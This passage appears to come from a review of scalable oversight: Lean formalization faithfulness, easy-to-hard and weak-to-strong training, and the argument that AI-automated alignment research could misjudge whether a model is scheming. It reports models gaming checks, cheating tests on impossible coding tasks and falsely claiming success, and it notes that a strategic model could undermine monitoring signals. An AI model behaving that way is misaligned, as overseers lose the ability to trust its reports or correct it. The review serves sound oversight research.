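Lean shows that a theorem follows as written, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the formal version of the matrix result doesn't allow division, while the manuscript's main theorem does. Maier considers this a small difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite number systems, removing division doesn't change the exponent. But someone who understood the mathematics had to notice the difference and judge that it was small.

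*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of how a small change can make a theorem trivial. It is a standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. This means that there is one point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Swapping the order of x and y changes the statement to "for every point y, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at y." This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think that the original theorem had been proved.

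*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur when models translate university-level mathematics into Lean. A GPT-5.2-based agent produced valid Lean for 87.2% of 227 statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed errors in most of the rejected translations. Newer models do much better. A review of 54 rejections for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge.

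In the same study, letting the agent see Lean's error messages led it to work toward the wrong check. The share of valid statements rose greatly, but nearly half of the increase came from statements that failed the test of meaning. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, had a similar problem. It was least reliable on incorrect steps, which most needed checking. Its translations were unfaithful for 18% of those steps and 2% of correct ones, often because the system had silently corrected the student's mistake to make the statement valid.

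A program can rule out some of these failures. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof only if its statement is identical to a trusted copy, so a model can't prove an easier theorem or redefine a term to make the problem trivial. However, a person has to write or approve the trusted copy. Bloom reviewed all 18 conjectures that the pair had translated automatically. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that no automatic test can replace this review, since whether two statements mean the same thing isn't a question of syntax. Even so, the person now reads a short statement instead of checking a long proof.

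### Easier tasks that people can label

For tasks that no program can check, overseers can try easy-to-hard generalization, which needs gold labels only for easy questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The paper also noted that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

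Weak-to-strong training instead uses flawed labels for the hard questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns, who had also led the work on contrast-consistent search, used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors. A stronger model learned from the weak model's labels, and the team measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

G = (s − w) / (c − w),

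where w is the accuracy of the weak model, s that of the strong model trained on its labels, and c that of the strong model trained on gold labels. If these are 60%, 74% and 80%, G is 0.7. The strong models usually outperformed their supervisors, but G was much lower for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer than for standard language tasks.

Both methods probably work by showing a pretrained model which task to do, much as random labels did in tests of ICM. If so, easy labels can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

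Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. Their own easy-to-hard probe was unreliable under stress tests, and training it on more easy datasets made little difference in preliminary experiments on GSM8K. Poulis and colleagues tested a counting probe that barely beat chance even on a longer version of its own task.

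Training the model itself may carry over better than training a probe. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each competition test, using labels from tool-checked voting rather than from people, and scored it on the other tests.

| Trained on | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% |
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 14.7% |
| AMC | 15.1% |
| AIME 2024 itself | 20.8% |

Training on the easiest test produced about half the gain of training on AIME itself. Some of this gain may come from writing shorter, clearer solutions, as in the original TTRL experiments. Writing that way would help on any mathematics test but wouldn't help a model judge a research proposal.

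Training on easy labels also doesn't show whether a model has learned to find the right answer or to predict the answer a careful person would give. On easy questions, the two are nearly always the same, so either kind of model would score equally well in training. They would differ only on questions that people get wrong, and the training set contains none of those.

### Open-ended research

Some research tasks cannot be checked by a program and have no easier version that is clearly similar enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Under one widely discussed plan, AI agents would do more and more of this research for each new generation of models. The plan ends in an overall estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.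 The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents themselves are not scheming.

The argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is working out what an experiment on a weaker or safer model implies about a dangerous one, which is necessary because nobody can safely test the dangerous behavior directly. Another is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate.

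An agent trained on human approval will make mistakes on such tasks, and the mistakes that remain after training will be the ones reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If training removes only the errors they catch, 90% of the remaining errors will be of the second kind. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it. Their arguments may eventually become too complex for people to follow.

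The results can mislead even if every paper is sound given its assumptions, because the papers may share an assumption that is false. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, then reads ten reassuring papers. Each was certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming and had a one-in-three chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and would have been reassuring either way, the probability is about 1 in 6, and more papers with the same assumption would barely lower it.

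In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because an overconfident estimate could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

### How strong the argument is

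One reply is that evaluating research is easier than doing it, as Jan Leike argued in 2022 when he led alignment research at OpenAI. This holds for much of the work, because reviewers can rerun code and repeat experiments. It is less convincing when reviewers must judge what the experiments imply about a more capable model, which is where, according to the argument, errors would go undetected.

Another reply is that human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence, so AI research should fairly be compared with human research. Bowkis and colleagues accept this comparison and give reasons why AI agents' errors would be harder to spot, but they don't measure undetected errors in either kind of research. Their examples from current models are mostly cruder errors. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely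 reported success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today.

The most promising reply may be to make each model only slightly more capable than the last, so that a mistaken method might fail visibly while the consequences are still minor. This would restore some of the error correction that, according to the argument, is missing. It wouldn't help if a problem appeared only above some level of ability, or if every model inherited the same false assumption.

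Some people also expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve their judgment on uncheckable ones. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognize good writing and so can train a model on it directly. Human feedback on whether a safety experiment is relevant, however, is unreliable.

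Overseers could instead break a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two models debate an answer until the dispute comes down to a point that a person can settle. This could help a great deal if the smaller questions are easier. Existing versions of this approach don't yet solve the problem of the ten papers, because combining the smaller answers requires knowing which ones share an assumption. A model acting strategically could also weaken any signal that relies on its own outputs.

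### The validation problem

Overseers most need these methods on tasks without gold labels, where they have no direct way to tell when a method has failed. A method may work on such a task, but the evidence that it does has to come from other tasks.

Methods that don't train on gold labels often still depend on them in less obvious ways. Canavan and colleagues used labelled mathematics problems to choose which layer of the model their probes would read. In another study, He and colleagues recommend using the time a model takes to collapse to predict, without labels, how well it would learn from gold labels. But they detect collapse from the share of correct rewards, which can't be measured without gold labels.

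Researchers can get closer by testing methods on questions whose answers exist but which the judges can't work out. One example is ICM's test on the gender of bloggers. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and research projects completed after a model's training data ends. For the research projects, an agent would start from the early notes, and researchers would compare its conclusions with the known result.

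Such tests can reveal bad methods, but passing them gives limited assurance. If a method succeeds in all 20 subjects tested, its failure rate across similar subjects could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That calculation assumes the next subject is drawn at random from the same pool as the first 20, and a subject that nobody can grade may well be different.
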